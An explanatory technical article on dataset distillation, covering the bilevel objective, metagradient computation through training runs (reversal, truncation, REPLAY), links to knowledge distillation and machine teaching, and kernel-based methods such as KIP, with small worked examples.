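# Dataset distillation: synthetic training data optimised for its effect on a model

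## Training data as something to optimise

Dataset distillation is a group of machine-learning techniques that replace a large training dataset with a very small synthetic one. An optimisation program adjusts the synthetic examples until a model trained on them performs about as well as one trained on the original data. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) set out the problem and showed that ten synthetic images, one per digit, could train a classifier of handwritten digits. Some later papers use the name "dataset condensation". The practical benefits are that a distilled dataset takes up little storage and trains a model quickly. Wang and colleagues were also interested in the purely scientific question of how much information a training set holds and how far it can be compressed.

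Dataset distillation produces a *distilled set*, a small synthetic dataset whose examples an optimiser has tuned for their effect on a model. The optimiser has to tune them using a particular model, and the same data may help a different model much less. How much less it helps is the main open question about the technique.

### Training as a function

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten digits. The numbers inside it that training can change are its weights. Its architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections, normally stays as the designer left it. Training has to begin from some set of weights, the *initialisation*, which usually consists of random numbers. A *loss* then measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples; the usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which is large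 when the network gives the correct category a low probability. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(D,\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $D$ the training data, $\ell$ the loss and $\eta$ the *learning rate*, which sets the length of the step. Ordinary training repeats the step tens of thousands of times or more, each time on a small batch of examples. Researchers then judge the network by its *test accuracy*, the share of examples it labels correctly among those kept out of training.

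Training can be treated as a single function that takes a dataset, starting weights and settings such as the learning rate, and returns the final weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, add a second function that scores the trained model. If $z$ is the part of the setup being adjusted, $A$ the training algorithm and $\phi$ the scoring function, then $\phi(A(z))$ is the trained model's score. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is the *metagradient*. When $z$ is the training data, the metagradient gives the direction in which to change the data to raise the score.

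A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how the pieces interact. It predicts $y = \theta x$, its loss is half the squared error, and its learning rate is 0.5. It trains on one example, $x = 1$ with $y = 2$. From a starting weight of 0, the first two steps move the weight to 1 and then 1.5. From a starting weight of 4, they move it to 3 and then 2.5. Both runs would approach 2 with more steps, but after a short run the weight still depends heavily on where it started.

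### Solving for the data

Machine learning normally optimises weights for fixed data, whereas dataset distillation optimises the data for a fixed training procedure. Suppose that the one-weight model should end at 2, and that the procedure allows a single step from a starting weight of 0. The true example, $x = 1$ with $y = 2$, moves the weight only to 1. A false example, $x = 1$ with $y = 4$, moves it exactly to 2. This example does not fit the relation $y = 2x$, but it is the right training example for this procedure. Its effect depends on the starting weight, however, and from 4 it would not move the weight at all.

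With real networks nobody can read off the answer like this, so the search goes by trial and correction. Yu, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Dataset Distillation*, a review of the field, describe the basic method as two nested loops. The *inner loop* trains a network on the current synthetic data for some number of steps. The *outer loop* measures the loss of that trained network on the real data, traces the loss back through the training steps to the synthetic examples, and changes the examples to reduce it. In symbols, with $S$ for the synthetic set, $T$ for the real one, $\theta^S$ for the weights that training on $S$ produces, and $\alpha$ for the outer loop's own step size,

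$$S \leftarrow S - \alpha\,\nabla_S\,\ell(T,\theta^S)$$

Dataset distillation optimises the pixels of synthetic images, much as ordinary training optimises a network's weights. The network's weights are a by-product, which the program discards or resets between rounds. Many methods replace the final loss with a quantity that takes less compute to calculate.

The score in this scheme can measure something other than accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues require only that it be differentiable, meaning that it varies smoothly enough with the model's weights to have a gradient. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) tried some odd targets in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They trained one language model to rephrase Wikipedia articles, and rewarded it for rephrasings that would push a second model, GPT-2, towards a chosen target. One target was a QR code. After GPT-2 had trained on the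 rephrasings in the ordinary way, the directions in which the weights in a 21-by-21 patch of its output layer had changed formed the code. Another target was to make that layer's weights smaller overall. These targets have no practical use in themselves, but they show that optimised data can teach a model something other than the task the data appears to be about.

### Sizes, labels and benchmarks

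Papers on images usually give the size of a distilled set in *images per class*, the number of synthetic images for each category, as *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026) does. Three datasets are common in these papers. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten categories, such as ships, and ImageNet-1K, much the largest and hardest of the three, has photographs in 1,000 categories. The total size of the distilled set depends on the number of categories. Ten images per class is 100 images for MNIST, or one for every 600 originals, and 10,000 images for ImageNet-1K.

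Each synthetic image also needs a label. A *hard label* names one category, while a *soft label* gives a probability for every category and usually comes from a model already trained on real data. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explained in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the relative probabilities of the wrong categories reflect how a classifier has learned to group things, which a hard label leaves out. For example, a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. In the original 2018 method, Wang and colleagues used hard labels and optimised only the images and the learning rates. Other methods also optimise the labels.

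### Neighbouring techniques

Dataset distillation takes its name from Hinton and colleagues' *knowledge distillation*, a different technique in which a *teacher* model produces soft labels and a *student* model, usually smaller, trains to reproduce them. On MNIST, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one, trained on hard labels without the large network's safeguards against overfitting, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one miscalibrated setting in its output layer, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

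Knowledge distillation compresses a model, whereas dataset distillation compresses a dataset. Yu and colleagues call the two related in concept and technically orthogonal. The distinction is harder to draw for "data-free" knowledge distillation, which also synthesises training examples because the original ones are unavailable. Yu and colleagues separate this method from dataset distillation by input and purpose. It starts from a teacher and aims to produce a good student, with no limit on the number of examples, while dataset distillation starts from a dataset and is limited to a small, fixed number of examples. In practice the two can overlap. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) notes that dataset distillation may use information from a teacher, and a distilled set with a teacher's soft labels contains information from both that teacher and the original data.

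A *coreset* is a small subset of real examples that stands in for the whole dataset. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, define the task as finding the subset, within a size limit, that gives a model trained on it the best performance on new data from the same source. The goal is nearly that of dataset distillation, but a coreset method can only keep or discard existing examples. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable, so practical methods follow rules of thumb. Herding, for instance, picks examples whose average lies close to that of the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes coresets more prone to poor solutions, since an optimiser can adjust every part of a synthetic image, though their argument is about what is possible in principle. According to Moser and colleagues, random selection is competitive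 on large and varied datasets but tends to fall behind when the subset is less than about 10% of the data, and distilled sets are usually far smaller than that.

Readers are most likely to be familiar with ordinary synthetic data. A developer has a language model write exercises or rephrase web pages, or has an image generator produce photographs, and trains another model on the output. The generator is designed to produce realistic samples. The developer may filter them for quality and keep whatever recipe works best, but doesn't calculate how each example affects the trained model and use the result to adjust the example. Data is "optimised" here if it was made with that feedback, which is hard to judge from appearance. Distilled images can look like noise, while the rephrasings of Thrush and colleagues, which were also optimised, were text about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Some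 dataset distillation methods use an image generator and optimise its inputs instead of pixels. Data that hasn't been optimised can still have effects its author didn't intend. Research on *subliminal learning* has shown that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no evident connection to that trait.

### Machine teaching

The idea of choosing examples for their effect on a learner is older than deep learning. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1, with negative examples below it and positive ones above. To place the threshold within 0.001, a learner that receives random examples needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner that can ask for the label of any point needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher who already knows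 the threshold needs to provide only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave the theory one of its basic measures, the *teaching dimension*, which is the number of examples an instructor must show, in the worst case, to single out one rule from a known collection. They required the examples to work for every learner whose answer agrees with the data, because otherwise the instructor and learner could agree on a code in which the choice of examples names the rule.

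Teaching an arbitrary learner can require many examples. In one construction, one rule calls every item positive, and for each item, another rule calls only that item negative. To teach an arbitrary learner the first rule, the instructor must show every item, because the rule that calls only an omitted item negative would still fit the examples. An instructor who knew that the learner assumes every item is positive until it meets a counterexample would need no examples. Much of the compression in dataset distillation also comes from relying on knowledge of the learner, and this reliance makes it fragile.

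Later work on machine teaching gives the instructor the knowledge that Goldman and Kearns withheld. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, calls such an instructor almost omnipotent because it knows the target and how the learner will respond to any data, though it can act only through examples. The formal problem is again two nested optimisations, where the inner one trains the learner and the outer one chooses the data. Wang and colleagues distinguished their method from this work on the ground that machine teaching needs a target model. This overstates the difference, because Zhu and colleagues also allow the instructor to aim for low error on a set of evaluation examples, without a target model.

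Zhu and colleagues also work through a small case that shows how exactly the data can depend on the learner. The instructor wants to convey a line through the origin with slope $\theta^*$. If the learner fits lines by ordinary least squares, one point on the line is enough. If the learner uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on a setting $\lambda$, the same point produces too shallow a slope. The instructor must move the label off the line to compensate, from $\theta^* x$ to

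$$\theta^* x + \frac{\lambda\,\theta^*}{x}$$

If the target slope is 2, $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the label has to be 3 instead of 2 for the ridge learner to find the target slope. An ordinary least-squares learner trained on the same point finds a slope of 3.

### The proxy model and the final model

Dataset distillation involves two models. The *proxy model* guides the optimisation of the data, through its training or its internal quantities. The *final model* is the one somebody later trains on the finished data. Early experiments often made the two as alike as possible, but anyone who publishes a distilled dataset has little control over the final model others train on it.

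Distillation is easiest when the final model has the same architecture and starting weights as the proxy. In this setting, Wang and colleagues used 100 synthetic images to reach 96.6% test accuracy on MNIST and 54.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 99% and 80% from training on the full real datasets. Optimisation can fit the images to any quirk of those particular starting weights, and the images often looked like random noise.

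The task becomes harder when the architecture stays the same but the starting weights change. Wang and colleagues found that images made for one initialisation did not work well with others. They therefore optimised a separate set of 100 images across many random initialisations and tested it on 200 networks not used in the optimisation. Average accuracy was 79.5% on MNIST and 36.8% on CIFAR-10. These figures are lower than those for a fixed start because the images had to work for many starting points, even though they were optimised to do so. The difference does not measure how much accuracy is lost when images made for one start are used with another. The new images were more legible, however, and showed recognisable features of their categories.

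The final model resembles the proxy least when their architectures differ. Some distillation methods adjust synthetic images so that they produce the same gradients in the proxy as real images do. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports criticism that the resulting sets favour examples with large gradients and so generalise less well to architectures not used in the optimisation. In machine teaching terms, the instructor no longer fully knows the learner and has to guess what it is like. Zhu and colleagues show that even a small gap in knowledge can matter. If the instructor knows that the learner uses ridge regression but does not know $\lambda$, no finite set of examples will teach the slope exactly.

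Besides the starting weights and architecture, the rule for updating the proxy's weights also affects whether the data works. Thrush and colleagues compared plain gradient descent on small batches with Adam, a common variant that adapts the step length for each weight. The optimised data had the intended effect when the proxy used Adam, but not when it used plain gradient descent, even when they trained the final model with Adam.

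## Computing gradients through the training of a model

Dataset distillation relies on the metagradient, the derivative of the final loss with respect to the synthetic data. This is harder to calculate than the ordinary gradient with respect to the current weights, which any deep-learning library calculates in one backward pass. Synthetic pixels affect the final loss through every weight update that used them, so the program has to apply the chain rule to the whole training run. This is straightforward for a few training steps, but over thousands of steps it takes a great deal of memory, and even an exact metagradient can be useless for improving the data.

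### The two-level objective

Wang and colleagues began with the shortest possible inner loop, a single step of gradient descent. They looked for the synthetic set $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim p(\theta_0)}\Big[\,\ell\big(T,\;\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\ell(S,\theta_0)\big)\Big]$$

The expression $\theta_0-\eta\nabla_{\theta_0}\ell(S,\theta_0)$ gives the network's weights after one gradient step on the synthetic data $S$, and the outer $\ell$ is the loss of that updated network on the real data $T$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting weights drawn from a distribution $p(\theta_0)$, such as the usual random initialisation. If every network starts from the same weights, no average is needed.

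The algorithm starts from random synthetic images and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a batch of real examples and several sets of starting weights (Wang and colleagues used 4 to 16).
2. From each set of starting weights, take one gradient step on the synthetic data.
3. Measure the loss of each updated network on the real batch.
4. Add up these losses, differentiate the sum with respect to the synthetic pixels and the learning rate, and move both a little way downhill.

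The loss has to be differentiable twice, because the inner step already contains a gradient and the outer loop differentiates through it.

### A worked example with one weight

The one-weight model $y=\theta x$ is small enough to do all this by hand. Its loss is again half the squared error and its learning rate 0.5. Suppose that the real data are best fitted by $\theta=3$, with a real loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. One step on a synthetic point $(x,y)$ gives

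$$\theta_1=\theta_0-0.5\,x(\theta_0x-y)=(1-0.5x^2)\,\theta_0+0.5\,xy$$

Training starts from $\theta_0=0$ with the synthetic point $(1,2)$. The inner step moves the weight to 1, where the real loss is 2 and its derivative with respect to the weight is $1-3=-2$. Raising the label by a small amount raises the updated weight by half that amount. By the chain rule, the derivative of the real loss with respect to the label is $-2\times0.5=-1$. An outer step of size 4 therefore changes the label from 2 to $2-4\times(-1)=6$. The new point $(1,6)$ takes the weight from 0 to 3.

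If the weight starts at 2, however, the same point moves it to 4, which is no closer to 3. The point $(\sqrt2,\,3\sqrt2)$ makes the factor $1-0.5x^2$ equal to zero, so the starting weight disappears from the formula and one step moves the weight to 3 from any starting value.

Averaging over starting weights pushes the optimiser towards the better point. If starting weights of 0 and 2 are equally likely and $x$ is fixed at 1, the best label is 5, and the two runs end at weights of 2.5 and 3.5. Both runs can reach 3 only if $x$ changes.

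The synthetic point $(\sqrt2,\,3\sqrt2)$ also lies on the line of the real relation, $y=3x$, while $(1,6)$ does not. This matters if the training procedure changes. Further steps on $(1,6)$ move the weight from 3 to 4.5, then to 5.25 and towards 6, while further steps on $(\sqrt2,\,3\sqrt2)$ leave it at 3. If the learning rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the first step from 0 on the point on the line reaches only 1.5, but later steps still approach 3. In this small model, optimising for many starting weights also protects against changes that were not part of the optimisation, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

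### How many points a linear model needs

Wang and colleagues carried out the same calculation for linear regression with any number of inputs. Let the model have $d$ inputs and therefore $d$ weights, let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $m$ synthetic inputs, and let $y$ hold their labels. One step gives

$$\theta_1=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{m}X^{\top}X\Big)\theta_0+\frac{\eta}{m}X^{\top}y$$

Training reaches the optimum from every possible start only if the bracket is zero, as the factor $1-0.5x^2$ was above. Then $X^{\top}X$ must be a multiple of the identity matrix, which has rank $d$. Since $X$ has $m$ rows, $X^{\top}X$ has rank at most $m$, so $m$ must be at least $d$. The argument assumes that the real data determine a single best set of weights.

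In a linear model, a training example can move the weights only along the direction of its own input. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, some direction is perpendicular to all the examples, and no number of training steps moves the weights in that direction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a linear regression on the pixels would need at least 784 synthetic images to work from any initial weights.

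This bound does not apply to neural networks, and a distilled set does not need to work from every possible set of starting weights. Wang and colleagues still took the result as a hint that a small distilled set is unlikely to work unless the loss behaves similarly around the different starting weights. They therefore restricted their experiments to distributions of that kind, such as weights drawn from a standard random initialisation scheme or taken from networks already trained on a related task.

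### The 2018 results

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues extended the inner loop to several steps. Each step had its own small batch of synthetic images and its own learned learning rate, and training could repeat the whole sequence. Splitting the same number of images across many steps worked far better than using them all in one. The resulting distilled set includes the order of the images and a list of learning rates as well as the images themselves.

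Training on ten images from a fixed set of starting weights raised an MNIST classifier's test accuracy from 12.9% to 93.8%. The table compares the 100-image sets described earlier, which used ten steps and three passes, with simple alternatives made from real images.

| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, fixed start | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Distilled, random starts | 79.5% | 36.8% |
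| Random real images | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| Best of many random real sets | 73.0% | 23.4% |
| Cluster centres of real images | 76.4% | 22.5% |
| Average image of each category | 77.1% | 22.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the distilled images were clearly better than any alternative, though still far below the full dataset. On MNIST with randomly initialised networks, they beat the plain average of each digit by only about two points, while accuracy varied between networks with a standard deviation of eight points. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which involves no training and gives each test image the label of the closest stored example, reached 92.2% on MNIST with cluster centres as the stored examples.

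Distillation looked most useful for adapting a network whose weights were known. Wang and colleagues took AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet, and optimised one image per category to adapt it to CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. This gave 38.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% from the full bird dataset and 7.1% from one random real image per category. When the exact weights were unknown, the benefit could disappear. In one experiment, 100 distilled images were used to turn networks trained on photographs of house numbers into MNIST classifiers. Accuracy was 96.2% with a single known network but 85.2% across a range of networks, slightly lower than with cluster centres of real images. With a different outer loss, the same procedure can make a network misclassify a chosen category.

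### Why long training runs are hard to differentiate

Suppose that training takes $n$ steps. Let $s_t$ be its state after $t$ steps, meaning the weights and anything else that the update rule keeps, and let $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,S)$ be one update. Engstrom and colleagues set out the standard way to calculate the metagradient of a score $\phi$. The program starts from the end of training and works backwards:

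$$a_n=\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial s_n},\qquad a_t=a_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t},\qquad \nabla_S\,\phi=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}a_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial S}$$

Here $a_t$ measures how a small change to the state at step $t$ would alter the final score. At each step, the program multiplies $a_t$ by the direct effect of the data on that step. The sum of these products is the metagradient.

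These derivatives depend on $s_t$, so the program needs the states in reverse order, after training has already overwritten them. Saving them all can take tens of terabytes, because a network with a gigabyte of weights may go through tens of thousands of updates (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015, *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*). Also saving the intermediate results of every operation would take terabytes even for MNIST, according to Engstrom and colleagues. In dataset distillation, according to Yu and colleagues, memory use grows in proportion to the number of inner steps, so researchers keep the inner loop short, the networks don't finish training, and accuracy suffers.

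Computing time also rises, because the backward pass has to differentiate a computation that already contains a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues reported that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and noted in 2025 that it lacked the specialised software that speeds up normal training. *GradMem* (2026) has since described an implementation that, for GPT-2 and sequences of 1,024 tokens, cuts the time for this operation from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes.

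The gradient can also be unstable, which more memory and faster software do not fix. Going back one step multiplies $a_t$ by another factor, which in the one-weight model is $1-\eta x^2$. If the factor is 0.5, the influence of early data halves with every step and soon vanishes. If it is $-1.1$, the influence grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues saw this growth when they trained a small network for 50 steps. At high learning rates, the gradient became so erratic that it was useless for predicting the effect of a moderate change. To avoid this, they started with low learning rates and stopped optimising when the gradient began to grow.

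Over a long training run, metagradients can grow too large for the number format used to store them. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter language model on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps, and calculated a score for how each block of training text had affected its final loss on arithmetic problems. The metagradient grew by only 0.4 to 0.5% per step as it was computed backwards through training. Over the full run, 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, while the usual 32-bit number format stops near $10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

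### Reversing, truncating or skipping the training run

Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing the states by running the training backwards. In plain gradient descent this is difficult, because the gradient that produced an update depends on the earlier weights, which are the unknown. Gradient descent with momentum also keeps a velocity $v$, a running average of past gradients:

$$v_{t+1}=\gamma v_t-(1-\gamma)g_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,v_{t+1}$$

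Given the latest weights and velocity, a program can subtract $\eta v_{t+1}$ to recover the earlier weights, recalculate the gradient $g_t$ there, and then solve for the earlier velocity. On a real computer, this fails without a correction because multiplying the velocity by $\gamma$, which is below 1, discards its last digits, and dividing by $\gamma$ to reverse the step magnifies the error each time. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored just the lost digits. With $\gamma=0.9$, these digits take about 0.15 bits per number per step, roughly 1/200 of the storage needed for the number itself.

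Maclaurin and colleagues ran training in reverse mainly to tune learning rates and similar settings, but they also optimised training images in the same way. Starting from ten blank images, one for each digit, they adjusted every pixel to improve accuracy on MNIST, three years before Wang and colleagues named the problem. Running training in reverse hasn't become the standard approach for large models. Engstrom and colleagues note that it requires a number format that large-scale training does not support. The update rule must also be reversible.

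Truncated backpropagation saves memory by going back only a limited number of steps and treating everything earlier as fixed. *OnlineCache* (2026) addresses a related problem, differentiating through the 30 steps by which a model generates an image. Storing the whole chain took over 400 gigabytes, so the program differentiates one step at a time. Truncation causes a systematic error because it leaves out the data's effect on earlier steps. Suppose that the one-weight model trains for 500 steps on a single point with $x=1$ and a learning rate of 0.01. If the point's label rises by 1, the final weight rises by 0.99. A calculation that covers only the last 100 steps gives 0.63, and one that covers only the last step gives 0.01. With a single weight, truncation only makes the gradient too small, but in a network it can also change the gradient's direction.

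How much this matters depends on how short the segments are. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used metagradients to learn how much weight to give each training example. They divided a training run into as many as 20 segments and updated the weights after each one, which reduced the computation per update by a factor of up to 20. Segments of only a few steps did significantly worse, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of the approach. Lee and colleagues also got good results from short stretches. They continued training from a saved point for 100 steps, and tested the scores by removing some of the text and retraining. In a model with 152 million parameters, the typical rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was between 0.86 and 0.99. These correlations are for the loss at the end of the 100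 steps, not for the effect on the finished model.

Implicit differentiation skips the training run altogether. If training has converged to a minimum $\theta^*$ of the loss on the synthetic data, the gradient there is zero, and it has to remain zero when the data change slightly. This condition determines how the minimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dS}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial S}$$

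For the one-weight model, training on $(x,y)$ converges to $y/x$, and the formula correctly gives $1/x$ as the derivative with respect to the label. Neither the starting weight nor the number of steps affects the result. With $x=1$, the best label is now 3, which lies on the true line, whereas the best label for a single step was 6.

However, the formula only describes training that has converged to a well-defined minimum. The matrix to invert has a row and a column for every weight, so it has to be approximated for all but small networks. Engstrom and colleagues add that the method loses its guarantees when the loss has more than one minimum, as it does for neural networks, and that it cannot optimise a learning rate, because the learning rate does not appear in the loss. Very small datasets are also a problem, because a linear model with fewer synthetic examples than weights has many equally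 good minima, and the matrix has no inverse. Which minimum the training reaches depends on the starting weights, which the formula leaves out.

### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, calculates exact metagradients by saving a few training states and recalculating the others as needed. Suppose that training takes 1,000 steps. REPLAY runs it once and saves every hundredth state. It then returns to the state saved at step 900, repeats the final 100 steps while saving every tenth state, and repeats the final ten steps while saving every state. It differentiates back through those ten steps, deletes their states, and recalculates the ten before them. *GUILD* (2026), which uses REPLAY to measure how individual demonstrations affect a trained robot, explains that storing hundreds of intermediate models would take an impractical amount of memory.

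If REPLAY splits each stretch of training into $k$ parts, it stores on the order of $k\log_k n$ states and carries out the equivalent of $1+\log_k n$ training runs, plus the differentiation itself. For $n=1{,}000$ steps and $k=10$, this means about 30 stored states instead of 1,000, and four training runs instead of one. The repeated steps have to reproduce the original ones exactly, so the order of the data and every other random choice must stay fixed.

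REPLAY made it possible to compute metagradients for much larger models than before. Engstrom and colleagues used it on models of up to two billion parameters, although training the largest, the language model Gemma-2B, changed only a small set of added weights. They also used it on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. To select training examples for these two models, they calculated the effect of giving an example extra weight at one late step, which was step 2,800 of 3,125 for CLIP and 150 steps before the end for Gemma-2B. For CLIP, the gradient therefore had to pass back through only about 325 steps. These results provide little evidence about gradients through thousands of steps. In smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues optimised quantities that act throughout training. After fifty outer steps, their learning-rate schedule performed as well as the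 best one found by searching hundreds of alternatives.

### Exact gradients that do not help

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite or no use for optimisation, even though the algorithm is exact. A derivative describes only very small changes, and with these routines the slope could be quite different a short distance away. They measured this by changing the training data $z$ twice by the same small amount $h$ in a direction $v$, and comparing the two resulting slopes:

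$$\frac{\big|\,f(z+2hv)-2f(z+hv)+f(z)\,\big|}{h^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the score of the model trained on $z$, so the test needs three training runs and no metagradient. A low value means the slope is steady. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, training became smoother when Engstrom and colleagues widened the network, scaled down its final output, and moved the layers that normalise its internal values to before the activation functions. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones, and metagradients worked much better on them. Most people will train the final model in the ordinary way, so these changes create another difference between it and the proxy model. In a data-poisoning experiment, images that Engstrom and colleagues had optimised on a smooth version kept most of their effect under ordinary training.

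When training is smooth, the gradients can be very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used REPLAY to predict how a model's losses would change without a random 1% of its training data, then retrained the model to check. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one metagradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

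Lee and colleagues used the same method on their full 30,518-step run but did not get comparable results. They capped the size of the metagradient during the backward pass to prevent the overflow. This made all the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which is close to chance. The most likely reason is the length of the run, since the scores were accurate over short stretches of the same model's training.

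Even an accurate metagradient may apply only to the run that produced it. Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and the order of the data fixed when they retrained, so they were predicting one particular model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues scored the influence of the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or update rules, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Only broad patterns carried over between runs; for example, in each run, worked solutions and simple arithmetic facts appeared more than twice as often among the most influential blocks as in the data as a whole.

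Driss and colleagues had more success transferring what they learned from one model to another. They learned a rule that calculates each example's weight from a numerical summary of its content, instead of learning every weight separately. Rules learned on a small model also improved substantially larger models. Such a rule has relatively few adjustable numbers, so it has less room to fit the quirks of one training run. Distillation gives the optimiser far more freedom, since a single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values.

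## Solving the inner training exactly with kernels and linear models

For some models, a formula gives the trained weights directly, which avoids the long series of training steps that makes metagradients hard to calculate. The outer loop can differentiate this formula, so the calculation doesn't depend on the starting weights, the learning rate or the number of steps. This only works for models that are linear in the weights being trained, so these methods either approximate a neural network by a linear model or produce data for a model that is already linear.

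### Kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Let the rows of $X_s$ be the synthetic inputs and $Y_s$ their labels. The best weights are

$$W=(X_s^{\top}X_s+\lambda I)^{-1}X_s^{\top}Y_s=X_s^{\top}(X_sX_s^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}Y_s$$

The two expressions are equal but require different amounts of computation. The first inverts a matrix with one row and one column per input dimension, while the second inverts a matrix with one row and one column per synthetic example. For ten synthetic CIFAR-10 images, the first matrix is 3,072 by 3,072 and the second is 10 by 10.

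Predictions from the second expression depend on the inputs only through inner products, which measure how similar two inputs are. A *kernel* $K(x,x')$ is a function that first transforms both inputs into features and then takes the inner product of the features. If a kernel replaces the plain inner product, the model is still linear in the features but can be highly non-linear in the pixels. The predictions of kernel ridge regression for a set of test inputs $X_t$ are

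$$f(X_t)=K_{ts}\,(K_{ss}+\lambda I)^{-1}\,Y_s$$

Here $K_{ts}$ contains the similarity of every test input to every synthetic input, and $K_{ss}$ contains the similarities among the synthetic inputs. Each prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the synthetic examples. The inverse corrects for overlap, so two nearly identical examples don't count twice.

For distillation, real training examples take the place of the test inputs, and the outer loss is the squared difference between these predictions and the real labels:

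$$L=\tfrac12\big\|\,Y_t-K_{ts}(K_{ss}+\lambda I)^{-1}Y_s\,\big\|^2$$

Changing a synthetic pixel changes both kernel matrices. The only unfamiliar step in the chain rule is differentiating the inverse. With $A=K_{ss}+\lambda I$, the derivative is $d(A^{-1})=-A^{-1}(dA)A^{-1}$, so the program can reuse the inverse it has already calculated.

For the one-weight model, the formula reduces to $\theta=xy/(x^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.25$, the point $(1,3)$ gives a weight of 2.4. If the best weight for the real data is 3, the derivative of the real loss with respect to the label is $(2.4-3)/1.25=-0.48$, so the outer loop raises the label until it reaches 3.75. The instructor of the ridge learner in the machine-teaching example corrected for the penalty in the same way.

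### Kernel Inducing Points

Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, turned this calculation into a distillation algorithm called Kernel Inducing Points (KIP). At each step, the program draws a batch of real examples, calculates the loss above, and adjusts the synthetic images, and optionally their labels, to reduce it. If the images stay fixed, the loss is quadratic in the labels, so a second formula gives the best labels directly.

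KIP's connection with neural networks comes from its choice of kernel. When a network's weights move only slightly from their starting values $\theta_0$, its output changes almost linearly:

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The inner product of these features for two inputs is the *neural tangent kernel*. In a very wide network, many small weight changes add up to a large change in the output, so no single weight needs to change much and the approximation holds throughout training. At infinite width, under suitable scaling, the kernel no longer depends on the random starting weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes training such a network as equivalent to kernel regression. A network of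 ordinary width also changes its features as it trains, which a fixed kernel does not capture.

The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of synthetic examples, and the storage with the square. Inversion is trivial for 100 images, but 10,000 images take about a million times as much work. For small sets, filling in the matrix takes most of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found that the time per entry grew with the network's depth. For convolutional networks, it grew much faster with image size, especially with pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. On a single graphics processor, they could use pooling for only a few images, so most of their results come from simple kernels.

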